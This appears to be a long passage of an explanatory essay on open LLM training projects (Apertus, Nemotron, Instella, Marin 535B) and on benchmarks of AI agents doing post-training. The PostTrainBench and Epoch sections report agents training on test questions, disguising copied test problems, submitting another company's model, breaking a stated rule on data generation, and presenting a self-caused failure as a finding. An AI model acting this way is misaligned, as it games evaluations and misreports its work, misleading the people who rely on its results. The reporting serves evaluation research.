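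The team kept pages from sites that had no robots.txt file, so the rule is weaker than asking for consent. The team also kept only permissively licensed code, removed email addresses and bank account numbers, and discarded the 5 percent of web documents that its software rated most toxic in each of nine languages. These rules probably made the data easier to publish, because a developer has less to fear from listing its sources if it can defend every one.

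To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2 percent of tokens out of the loss:

loss = average of −log(probability of the correct token), over the remaining tokens

Whether the software leaves out a token depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage repeats. The model never learns those tokens and tends to go wrong when it reaches them. The team tested this with passages from old books that appeared up to 128 times in the training data, and the model recited them no better than passages it had never seen.

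However, the model largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 passages, all from much-copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The software chooses which tokens to leave out based on the preceding 50 tokens. Those differ between web copies because the line breaks differ, so the software leaves out different tokens in each copy.

### What went wrong at scale

Training was very stable, with no major loss spikes. Most of the problems came from the machine. Mismatched versions of two networking libraries made training speed erratic. A bug in the GPU driver overloaded some processor cores, and another in the Linux kernel crashed whole servers. On a GH200, the CPU can also use the GPU's memory, so Linux sometimes put its own data there and left too little room for training. The centre's engineers wrote a check that lets a server join a job only if at least 90 percent of its GPU memory is free.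 These fixes are now public, but they mainly help people with similar machines, such as JUPITER's users.

The researchers also tried switching to 8-bit arithmetic late in the run. Training became 26 percent faster, but the loss rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens, so they went back to 16 bits. The attempt failed even though DeepSeek had already published a detailed account of 8-bit training and members of the Swiss team had done research on it themselves.

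A poorly chosen learning rate may have done more harm than any of the bugs. The team used AdEMAMix, an optimizer that one of its contributors, Matteo Pagliardini, had helped to develop. AdEMAMix adds a second, much longer average of past gradients to the one that Adam uses:

update = learning rate × (m₁ + α × m₂) / (√v + ε)

Here m₁ and v are Adam's usual averages, m₂ is the long average, and α sets the weight of m₂. In a test with 1.5 billion parameters, the new optimizer lowered the loss from 2.037 to 2.002. When it was combined with several other changes, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens to match the loss of a standard design.

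But nobody had trained such a large model with AdEMAMix before, so there was no proven learning rate, and the team didn't have time to work one out. The 70-billion-parameter model improved less than expected near the end of training, and the researchers suspected that the rate had been too low. In tests for the next version, doubling the rate worked better. Meta's OPT-175B engineers had rescued their run by copying other people's settings, but a team that improves on the public recipe can't do that.

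The finished Apertus model scored 65.2 on MMLU, while Ai2's older OLMo 2, with less than half as many parameters, scored 71.9. The learning rate may be one reason, and another may be that about 40 percent of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English. On INCLUDE, a test in 44 languages, Apertus scored 57.0 and the same OLMo model scored 50.6.

### What the Swiss team borrowed and what it already knew

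| Part | From the public record | From the team's own expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public collections of web pages, code and mathematics | Opt-out rules, quality and toxicity filters |
| Tokenizer (splits text into tokens) | Adapted from the French company Mistral | Comparison of four candidates across 55 languages |
| Framework | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Changes for the new loss, optimizer and data |
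| Model design | Standard transformer with QK-Norm | A new activation function, xIELU |
| Post-training | Public prompts, and open-weight models as judges | A new preference-training method, QRPO |
| Operations | Standard software containers | The supercomputing centre's engineers |

The team used Megatron-LM instead of writing their own framework, but it lacked some features they needed, such as a built-in way to change the data mix during a run. To change the mix, they had to reset the framework's count of the text already used.

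The team also used Ai2's open release to test its own recipe. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text that OLMo 2 had processed in its first 20,000 updates, in the same order. The model reached OLMo 2's loss with 30 percent fewer tokens, though it had several loss spikes.

Researchers on the Apertus project had developed its activation function and preference method, and one had worked on its optimizer. The contributors also include 13 people from the supercomputing centre. Apertus is therefore good evidence that an expert public group can train a large model with public software, but much weaker evidence that people with only the software could do the same.

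### Apertus 1.5 and its discarded run

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, added images and audio. The team continued training the existing models, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger. Xu and colleagues write that "every stage of this report can be retraced from released artifacts". They released checkpoints from each major stage, the training and testing code, and a list of every data set with its version and licence. They also published the demonstrations and preference data used in post-training.

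The published material has small gaps. The criteria for some safety tests are secret because they could help people misuse the model. The team also downloaded some images from their original web addresses, so anyone repeating this later may find some missing.

The report openly describes the team's mistakes. The team threw away its first run with the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because it had doubled the learning rate. The higher rate had done well in small tests, but it didn't work in the full run, though it did help the larger model. The run had also left out the best English web pages, the mathematics and the code, because team members had stored the data in personal folders without a central list and the launch program found only part of it. Later the cluster automatically deleted some of the processed text, but the team could recreate it because it had kept the preparation scripts.

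Sharing a public machine also limited training. The larger model was trained on only half the planned tokens because the team moved the chips to its next project. Xu and colleagues think this is one reason the larger model was little better than the smaller one at handling images and audio.

### Nemotron: what Nvidia publishes and why

Some of the training text for Apertus 1.5 came from Nvidia. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron collections, one of web pages and one of code, supplied 22 percent of the text-only data in the stage when the Swiss team lowered the learning rate. The team also used Nvidia's public instruction-following problems in reinforcement learning experiments.

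Nemotron is also the name of Nvidia's own models. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a compressed copy of a 74-billion-parameter version, carries a permissive licence and links to Nvidia's public pre-training and post-training data. But these collections may be incomplete. When Nvidia introduced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, it promised to release the weights, training software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. Nvidia keeps the remaining data private, so outsiders can reuse most of the method but can't repeat the training exactly. This is probably why Xu and colleagues class Nemotron 3.5 as open-weight, even though they train on Nvidia's data themselves.

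They compared one of the smaller Nemotron models with Apertus and others before post-training. These are average scores:

| Tests | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3 32B | Nemotron 3.5 30B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 69.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 47.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 62.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| Multilingual | 52.3 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 53.6 |

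The third row leaves out one mathematics test that has no Nemotron score. Nemotron did better than the two fully open models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, although it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen, which was released without its training data, outscored all three in every row. Nvidia's larger models may well do better than the Nemotron model tested here.

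On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, which is due in early 2027. The company expects it to generate tokens five times faster, but outsiders can't check this until the release. In *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型*, 杨 (2026) reports that partners in Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, including Mistral, Databricks and the security company CrowdStrike, are contributing data and expertise. Data from so many companies may be harder to publish in full.

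In the same article, Nvidia vice president Kari Briski argues that open models are vital to American leadership and let developers adapt the technology using their own data. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to publish. A company that sells access to its model helps its competitors by publishing its training recipe, but Nvidia mostly sells chips, and anyone who follows its recipe needs a lot of them. Free models and data make those chips more useful, so Nvidia can profit even if it earns nothing directly from Nemotron. This fits the economists' prediction that people write knowledge down when somebody benefits from paying for it.

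### AMD's Instella on other hardware

AMD has another reason to publish, because much public training code was written for Nvidia's chips and customers may doubt that other chips will work as well. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that AMD trained entirely on its own chips and released in September 2026. The model has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. The release includes the code, settings, data mixes and a checkpoint from every major stage. AMD's training framework, Primus, runs on top of Nvidia's public Megatron-LM code, which therefore helps AMD sell competing chips.

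AMD's engineers also changed the model's design so that chips spend less time waiting for data from each other. Normally a chip has to finish a layer's attention calculation before it can send tokens to their experts. In Instella-MoE, the experts work from the result of the previous layer, so the chip can send tokens while it computes attention. This made pre-training 12.7 percent faster. In a test on 200 billion tokens, the new design had an average benchmark score of 50.38, against 50.33 for the usual one.

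In AMD's own tests, the finished model averaged 73.2, slightly ahead of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at 72.0. But pre-training on 7.1 trillion tokens took only about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 percent of the compute for the larger Apertus model. The run shows that the public tools work on AMD's chips at this scale, but it doesn't show that they would work equally well on thousands of chips.

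### What a new team would still need

A new team can now download trillions of tokens of filtered text, frameworks for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and tested settings for several model sizes. It can also download demonstrations, preference data and some problems for reinforcement learning. In 2022 BigScience had to work out much of this for itself.

Computing power is still the most obvious obstacle. Nvidia and AMD make their own chips, and the Swiss consortium includes the centre that runs Alps, so none of them had to rent thousands of chips at market prices. A team that rented them would also have to pay for mistakes like the discarded Apertus run.

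It would also need experienced people, though perhaps not many. Only six of the 17 core members behind the first Apertus report are in the 23-person core team for version 1.5. The project survived this turnover, which suggests that newcomers can learn the work fairly quickly. But they had people to ask, because the same three researchers led both versions and several other members of the first team stayed on as contributors. One of those who stayed, Valentina Pyatkin, had also worked on Ai2's Tülu 3, so the Swiss team had some of the experience behind the public recipes as well as the recipes themselves.

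## Marin 535B: a large model trained in public

The Marin project publishes its plans, forecasts and logs during training, whereas the Swiss team described its mistakes in reports released afterward. On 5 November 2026, Marin finished pre-training Marin 535B, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Only about ten people work full-time on Marin, while OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. The run is therefore a good test of how far a small team can get with public knowledge and enough chips.

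### How open development works

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) calls it an "open lab" that shares its experiments, settings and training logs as well as its models. According to Marin's Hugging Face page, the team records every experiment as an issue, a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The issue for the 535B run sets out the architecture, data and predicted loss, and anyone could follow the actual loss on a live dashboard.

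Outsiders can comment on the issues, talk to the team on Discord, or enter a contest to find the fastest way to train a model to a given quality. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) also recommends a program called mumwelt, which lets people ask questions about the project's records. Mumwelt might help with what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because a newcomer can look for the reason behind a decision without knowing which engineer to ask.

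Before a big run, the team publishes a forecast of how well the model will do, because it is easy to find a formula that fits a result once the result is known. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason. The forecast is also useful during the run, when a loss that drifts away from it may be the first sign of a bug.

To make a forecast, engineers train a series of small models and fit a formula to their losses. A common one is

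predicted loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute increases. Marin's team tested this approach with Delphi, a set of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model card, reports that the forecast for the largest model was within 0.2 percent of its final loss and used 1/300 of the compute needed to train that model.

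### The difficult 32B run

Marin's early runs were much less predictable. The project first aimed to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model, using 512 TPU cores that Google provided free. Hall writes that Marin 8B equalled or beat Meta's model on 16 of 19 tests. The team then started training a 32-billion-parameter model with settings that nobody had tested carefully, on spare TPUs that Google could take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) recounts that on most days only one person kept the run going.

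The loss spiked far more often than it had with the smaller model. Marin's retrospective mentions conflicting advice from people following the run in public, some of whom thought the run was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team carried on for about 70,000 updates but eventually had to add QK-Norm mid-run and move to a more reliable group of chips.

Ai2 had already used QK-Norm in OLMo 2, so Marin's team could have included it from the start. The difficulty in this case was knowing which published precautions the run would need. Public comments didn't settle this, because the team still had to decide whom to believe.

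Hall concluded that one full-time employee could not look after a run of this kind on borrowed chips. In 2025 the project joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to give academic researchers access to frontier AI, and could then hire more people.

### Two rehearsals

The team trained two mixture-of-experts models on Google's TPUs before attempting the 535B model. The first had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and processed a trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP. Liang (2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, and the actual loss was lower by less than 1 percent.

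Matching the forecast to within 1 percent rules out a disaster but doesn't settle finer questions of design. One percent of 2.252 is about 0.023, more than four times the improvement DeepSeek measured when it changed how it balanced experts in a 1-billion-parameter model. So the forecast could have come true even if the team had made a few mediocre design choices.

In theory, the 129B design needed 6.7 times less computation than the Delphi recipe to reach the same loss, but on TPUs it was only 3.6 times faster. Mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently, and this difference strongly influenced the later design.

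The second rehearsal was Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. It processed ten times as many tokens as the 129B model but needed only slightly more compute, about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Feuer, a large number of experts made training more efficient in theory, but the team had to weigh this against suiting its TPUs, keeping a very long run stable and generating text fast enough for later reinforcement learning. Snowball's base model used a tenth as much compute as Marin 32B but beat it on the tests that the team had published with the older model.

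Neither rehearsal had a loss spike. Dial, who led the design of the 535B model, treated this as a reason to stay close to the architecture they used. Changing it would make the rehearsals weaker evidence that the large run would be stable, so the expected improvement would have to be large enough to justify that.

### Designing for a deadline

Dial had 768 GB200 chips from 15 July and a December deadline, and allowed about 25 days to get everything working on the new hardware, 80 days for training and 15 days of slack. Training began in the second half of August, so the preparation probably took closer to five weeks. The run still finished almost four weeks before 1 December, the date Open Athena had announced in September.

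With 80 days available for training, another week of tuning the software before the launch would leave 73. The delay would pay off only if it raised the training speed by at least

80 / 73 − 1 ≈ 10 percent

Even a gain of that size might not justify delaying the run, because the engineers could make some improvements after it had started. They did so at least once, when they changed how the chips exchanged tokens.

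The Marin team gave up a good deal of speed by starting when it did. Each chip performed about 540 trillion useful operations a second, 21.5 percent of its peak. Nvidia's engineers got nearly twice that speed with DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of chip, and Nvidia later reported 1,648 trillion on the newer GB300. Those were Nvidia's own speed tests, and lower-precision arithmetic may explain some of the difference. But the results suggest that a team with more experience of this hardware, or more time, could have trained on many more tokens.

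Dial also explains why the team cared so much about avoiding failure. Marin was trying to approach the frontier, so a slightly worse model would be almost as useful to it, but a failed run would be worth very little. A company that wants to be its customers' first choice, by contrast, gets little value from a model that falls slightly short of the best. A conventional design would also let Marin's engineers, who had never done reinforcement learning on a model this large, apply more of the published experience of teams that had used similar models.

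Most of the design is therefore familiar, including QK-Norm, the z-loss penalty that Google used for PaLM, and the Muon optimizer that Moonshot used for Kimi K2. In three of every four layers, attention covers only the most recent 2,048 tokens, which saves computation on long texts.

The optimizer was a less common choice. Marin combined Muon with a method called Hyperball, which Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe. Hyperball keeps the size of each parameter matrix constant throughout training, where size means the norm:

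‖W‖ = √(sum of the squares of all the numbers in W)

It also fixes the size of each update before applying the learning rate. The learning rate then determines how far an update turns the matrix, and the matrix can't gradually grow or shrink. On models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that Muon learned 20 to 30 percent faster per token with Hyperball than with ordinary weight decay. They also found that a learning rate that worked well for one model size was more likely to suit another.

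This was important for Marin because nobody could afford to try several learning rates on the full model. The team fitted a formula to smaller runs instead:

Adam's learning rate = 0.0876 × tokens^−0.346 × width^−0.345 × √(tokens per batch)

The width, or the number of values that represent each token inside the model, is 6,144 for Marin 535B. With 18 trillion tokens in total and 46.1 million per batch, the formula gives a rate of about 0.00076. Muon's rate is 13/3 times as high, or about 0.0033. Doubling either the width or the total number of tokens lowers the rate by about 21 percent.

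The Swiss team had no such formula when it used a new optimizer for Apertus, and suspected afterwards that its learning rate had been too low. Anyone can now use Marin's formula, but only for a model with much the same design and optimizer. Liang co-wrote the Hyperball paper, so Marin's team also had an expert on the method.

### Faults that appeared before the launch

Before the launch, Dial worried most that there might be a problem nobody had thought to look for, so the engineers spent the last month testing heavily on the new hardware.

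One fault made the norm of the final layer's parameters collapse. It appeared only on GPUs, in about one run in ten, and in those runs it occurred at roughly one step in 10,000. A short test would usually miss it, but the full run had about 390,000 steps, so the collapse would have happened about 39 times if that run had been affected. A standard function for calculating norms caused the fault by giving wrong results when the software divided the matrix among several chips. Hyperball relies on norms to keep matrices at a constant size, which is probably why the error did so much damage. The engineers replaced the function with their own calculation.

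Another problem came from applying Hyperball to the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Training looked fine, but the team then tested higher learning rates for the embedding in a small model. The largest jump in the embedding's gradient was about 6 times the median at the original rate, about 60 times at a rate 20 percent higher, and about 700 times at a rate 40 percent higher, with the spikes still growing as training continued. A learning rate extrapolated from small runs could easily be wrong by 20 percent, so the original setting was much riskier than it looked. The team went back to plain Adam for the embedding.

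They also tested whether they still needed the z-loss penalty. Without it, the loss eventually diverged in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, so a shorter test could have suggested that the penalty was unnecessary. Hyperball keeps the final matrix at a constant size, but the model's output scores could still grow because the model multiplies the numbers entering that matrix by learned factors, which were free to grow.

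Marin's public issues record all the faults and their fixes, so other teams can avoid the same faults. None of the fixes is hard to write down, which supports the economists' view of tacit knowledge. Finding the faults depended more on skill, because somebody had to think of raising a learning rate that already seemed to work and notice a one-step anomaly in a graph.

### Where the text came from

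Marin took nearly all its text from other people's public collections. Held lists 152 sources totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a few large collections by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the European project High-Performance Language Technologies. The smaller sources include books, mathematics problems and records of AI agents at work.

The team first removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates across all the sources. It then removed another 14 billion tokens by deleting any document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark's answers, although exact matching can't catch a reworded question.

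Next, the software sorted what was left into 40 topics and five levels of quality, or 200 groups. The team then chose the proportion of each group by training small models on different mixtures, as Ai2 had done for Olmo 3. It trained just over 1,000 of these models, or about five per group, which is also Ai2's rule of thumb.

Marin publishes its processing code and the results of its small runs, but not its own copy of the text. Its software downloads each collection from the original creators, who can remove material at any time. Held gives the example of Hugging Face, which regularly removes files from its Stack v3 code collection when their owners object. Someone who repeats the process later will therefore get slightly different data. Ai2's release is better for an exact rerun, but Marin's approach gives creators more control over their work.

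### How large the run was

Two independent estimates of the training compute agree fairly well. The simple formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other estimate starts from the hardware. A GB200 chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and 80 days is about 6.9 million seconds:

768 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 6.9 million × 0.215 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second result is probably too high because it counts spare chips. In Wojdyla's example, each rack of 64 chips processes 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens at a time. Eleven racks would process 46.1 million tokens, the batch size Dial reports, so the twelfth rack was presumably in reserve. With 704 chips, the estimate falls to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

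The run used about three quarters as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's and a fifteenth as much as Llama 3 405B's. Open Athena calls it the largest open and live training run in history. Apertus used more than twice as much compute, but its developers published their material after training.

The model's quality is harder to judge because neither Open Athena nor anyone else appears to have published benchmark results for it by early December 2026. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the loss was in line with the forecast. The team had also predicted the model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. But it planned to improve the model during the run and described the prediction as a minimum. Beating it would be weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than Delphi's result, because the improvements could hide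 an error in the forecast.

### Who did the work and who paid

Hall names the people responsible for the launch, since long author lists often don't show who did what. Larry Dial led the work on the architecture, optimizer and training recipe. Will Held found most of the data, ran the mixture experiments and built the evaluations. Isaac Hodes tracked the questions the team had to answer before starting. Mark Muchane joined only weeks before the launch but worked on both the data and the training kernels, including Cursor's Mixture-of-Kittens code.

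Much of their relevant experience came from Marin itself, whose models had grown from 8 billion parameters to 129 billion in two years. They also had close ties to Stanford, which has one of the strongest AI departments in the world. Hall had been a research engineering lead there, and Held had studied scaling laws there. Liang is a Stanford professor who helped found two AI companies and led work on well-known benchmarks, according to the speaker's biography for his 2026 talk *Marin*.

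Hall missed most of the final preparations because of a family holiday and then weeks of illness, but the launch went ahead. By then the project no longer depended on what one founder knew. Its software now also handled some of the work that had exhausted the 32B team. When a chip failed, the system recovered automatically, and the engineers didn't set up an alarm to wake whoever was on call.

The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang donated the computing power. Training used roughly 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.8 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips. Renting GB200s would probably cost more. An estimate based only on the final run would also leave out the five weeks or so that the team had the chips before training began, nearly a third of the time between their arrival and the end of the run. Google had donated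 the computing power for the earlier models, from which the team learned much of what it needed.

### What an outsider could repeat

Marin's engineers trained a large model without serious trouble and without a frontier company's secrets. They used published methods, public data and their own code, which is now public too. Another organisation with the same chips and ten people of similar ability could probably do the same in less time, because it would start with Marin's records.

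The run is weaker evidence about people without such colleagues. Muchane's quick start suggests that a capable newcomer can become useful within weeks, but he had other engineers to help him. The 32B run better shows what happens when very few people rely on public advice. It produced a good model, but only after repairs and a change of hardware.

Openness had not brought many outsiders into the work either. The first substantial contributors from outside Open Athena and Stanford worked on Snowball's post-training, where one person can test an idea on a finished model with relatively few chips. Others may have used Marin's logs in their own projects without contributing back. An outsider who wants to practise large-scale pre-training still needs somebody to provide the cluster.

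## PostTrainBench and TasteVal: whether AI agents supply the missing skill

Marin's newcomers could learn from the engineers around them. A team without such colleagues can now use AI agents, which can write and run code and search the web. The models behind them have presumably learned from more public papers, logs and code on training than any engineer could read. Two tests from 2026 measured how well agents do parts of a training team's work. In March, agents were still far worse than companies' own staff at post-training small models. By October, the best model was choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts, at least on tasks small enough for one chip.

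### Ten hours with one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark and ten hours with one H100 chip to raise the model's score as far as it could. The agent could use the web and any method, but it got no training data, code or settings to start from. It was not allowed to train on the test questions or submit somebody else's finished model. The test covered four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

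In one published log, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to solve the programming problems in HumanEval. The agent found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38 percent complete. The agent switched to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37 percent. An experienced engineer would probably have timed a few steps before starting such a long run. But the agent recovered without help, and using Opus for the whole job cost $4.62.

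The averages over all the models and benchmarks were less impressive:

| What Rank and colleagues tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models without further training | 7.5 |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed about 36 percent of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. Much of this gain probably came from better formatting. Base models often fail because they write their answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt alone raised their average score to 18.1.

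The agents used published know-how, but all of them relied mainly on the most common method, training on demonstrations. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. They used GRPO after a round of training on demonstrations, as DeepSeek had described for R1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent.

The developers and the agents each had an advantage in this comparison. Companies spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training, but they want a model that is good at many things, while each agent had to improve only one score. This narrower goal helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max could train Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, a test of using software tools, when Google's own version scored 67 percent.

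### Agents that trained on the test

That result needs some caution because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on BFCL's test questions, which are stored in a file labelled "train". Rank and colleagues had another AI model inspect the code from every run, and they gave any run it flagged only the base model's score. The 89 percent therefore presumably came from a run that passed, but they acknowledge that the inspecting model can make mistakes.

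Other cases were less innocent. The inspector flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs, more than for any other agent. In one of them, Opus copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, repeatedly failed to train one model and then submitted Alibaba's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI account but did so several hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text it could see.

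This behaviour is a particular problem for beginners, who may mistake a high score for success. Checking the score requires knowing where test questions tend to leak, so a user may still need an expert even when an agent does much of the post-training.

Rank and colleagues tested models from early 2026 and before, and agents have improved since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores on PostTrainBench by giving agents more structure. One of them, AutoTrainess, sets out explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. Another, DataMaster, tracks the data the agent has already tried. The large gains from written procedures fit the economists' view of tacit knowledge. RSI-Dojo instead generates many practice tasks so that a model can learn post-training by doing it.

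### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can do badly on PostTrainBench because it writes poor code or because it chooses poor experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these two causes. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It can use 40 hours of computation on one H100 within a 120-hour limit.

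Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as choosing pre-training data, training language models and fine-tuning them, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each expert read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked with the same coding model and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted.

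The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip-hours the best expert needed / chip-hours the model needed for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while a human expert's run cost $9,123, including wages. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Results varied greatly between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

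Deciding what to try next, and when to believe a result, takes tacit judgement of the sort that Collins's physicists picked up by working with people who already had it. Opus 5.5 didn't learn this way, yet it used its experiments better than the experts did, so some of this judgement can be learned without personal contact. The result doesn't show that the public record was enough to teach it, because Anthropic may have trained the model on private material or on similar tasks.

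The experts were still better at accounting for random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It would be easy to add this particular habit of the strongest experts to an agent's instructions.

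The models' speed at reaching good results has also improved faster than the quality of their final results. Relative to the experts' final scores, the models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. They found none among the experts' submissions either, so these tasks may not have required invention.

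The larger doubt is whether the result would hold in frontier work, where researchers seldom have the quick, reliable scores that came with each task. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not attempted the harder version without scores. The tasks also ran on a single chip, so they couldn't test whether a model can tell which small-scale gains will carry over to a large run.

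### Where agents still need people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split between tasks with clear answers and tasks without them. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on mostly software tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

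Models also seem weaker at choosing what to work on, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time.

Epoch AI tested agents on its staff's work, such as planning research and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements in October. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

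Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a beginner can't safely ask a model to judge its own results.

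Similarly, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt. The figure doesn't show how skilled those people had to be, since a brief instruction would count as steering.

### A wider pool or faster experts

Suppose a beginner chooses experiments a tenth as efficiently as an expert, and both hand the choice to an agent that is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. The beginner becomes 23 times as efficient as before and the expert 2.3 times. The gap in skill disappears, which is the best argument that agents widen the pool of people who can train models. But a company with 10,000 times as many chips can still run 10,000 times as many experiments, and its agents choose them just as well.

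Experts probably keep some of their advantage, because they can catch a leaked test question or a badly chosen limit. Agents are already cheap and capable enough that many people who could not have post-trained a small model on a narrow task before can now do so. For near-frontier training, the evidence so far better fits the view that agents mostly raise the output of people who already have skill and chips. None of these tests required an agent to keep a large cluster running or to find rare faults like those Marin's engineers caught.

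Open training projects offer a harder test than invented tasks. One that has become a benchmark is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible and publish their code. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46 percent of the speed-up that people had achieved. That study is old by the standards of the field. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a low-budget version of the contest.

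The clearest case of a large gain comes from inside a frontier company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't learn much from the details, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently some of what Anthropic's staff know could be written down and would be useful to rivals, but agents trained on the public record wouldn't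 have it.

### Who controls the best agents

An outsider who relies on agents also depends on the few companies that own the strongest ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a team limited to an older model could lose a lot of time. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and far more computing power to run them.

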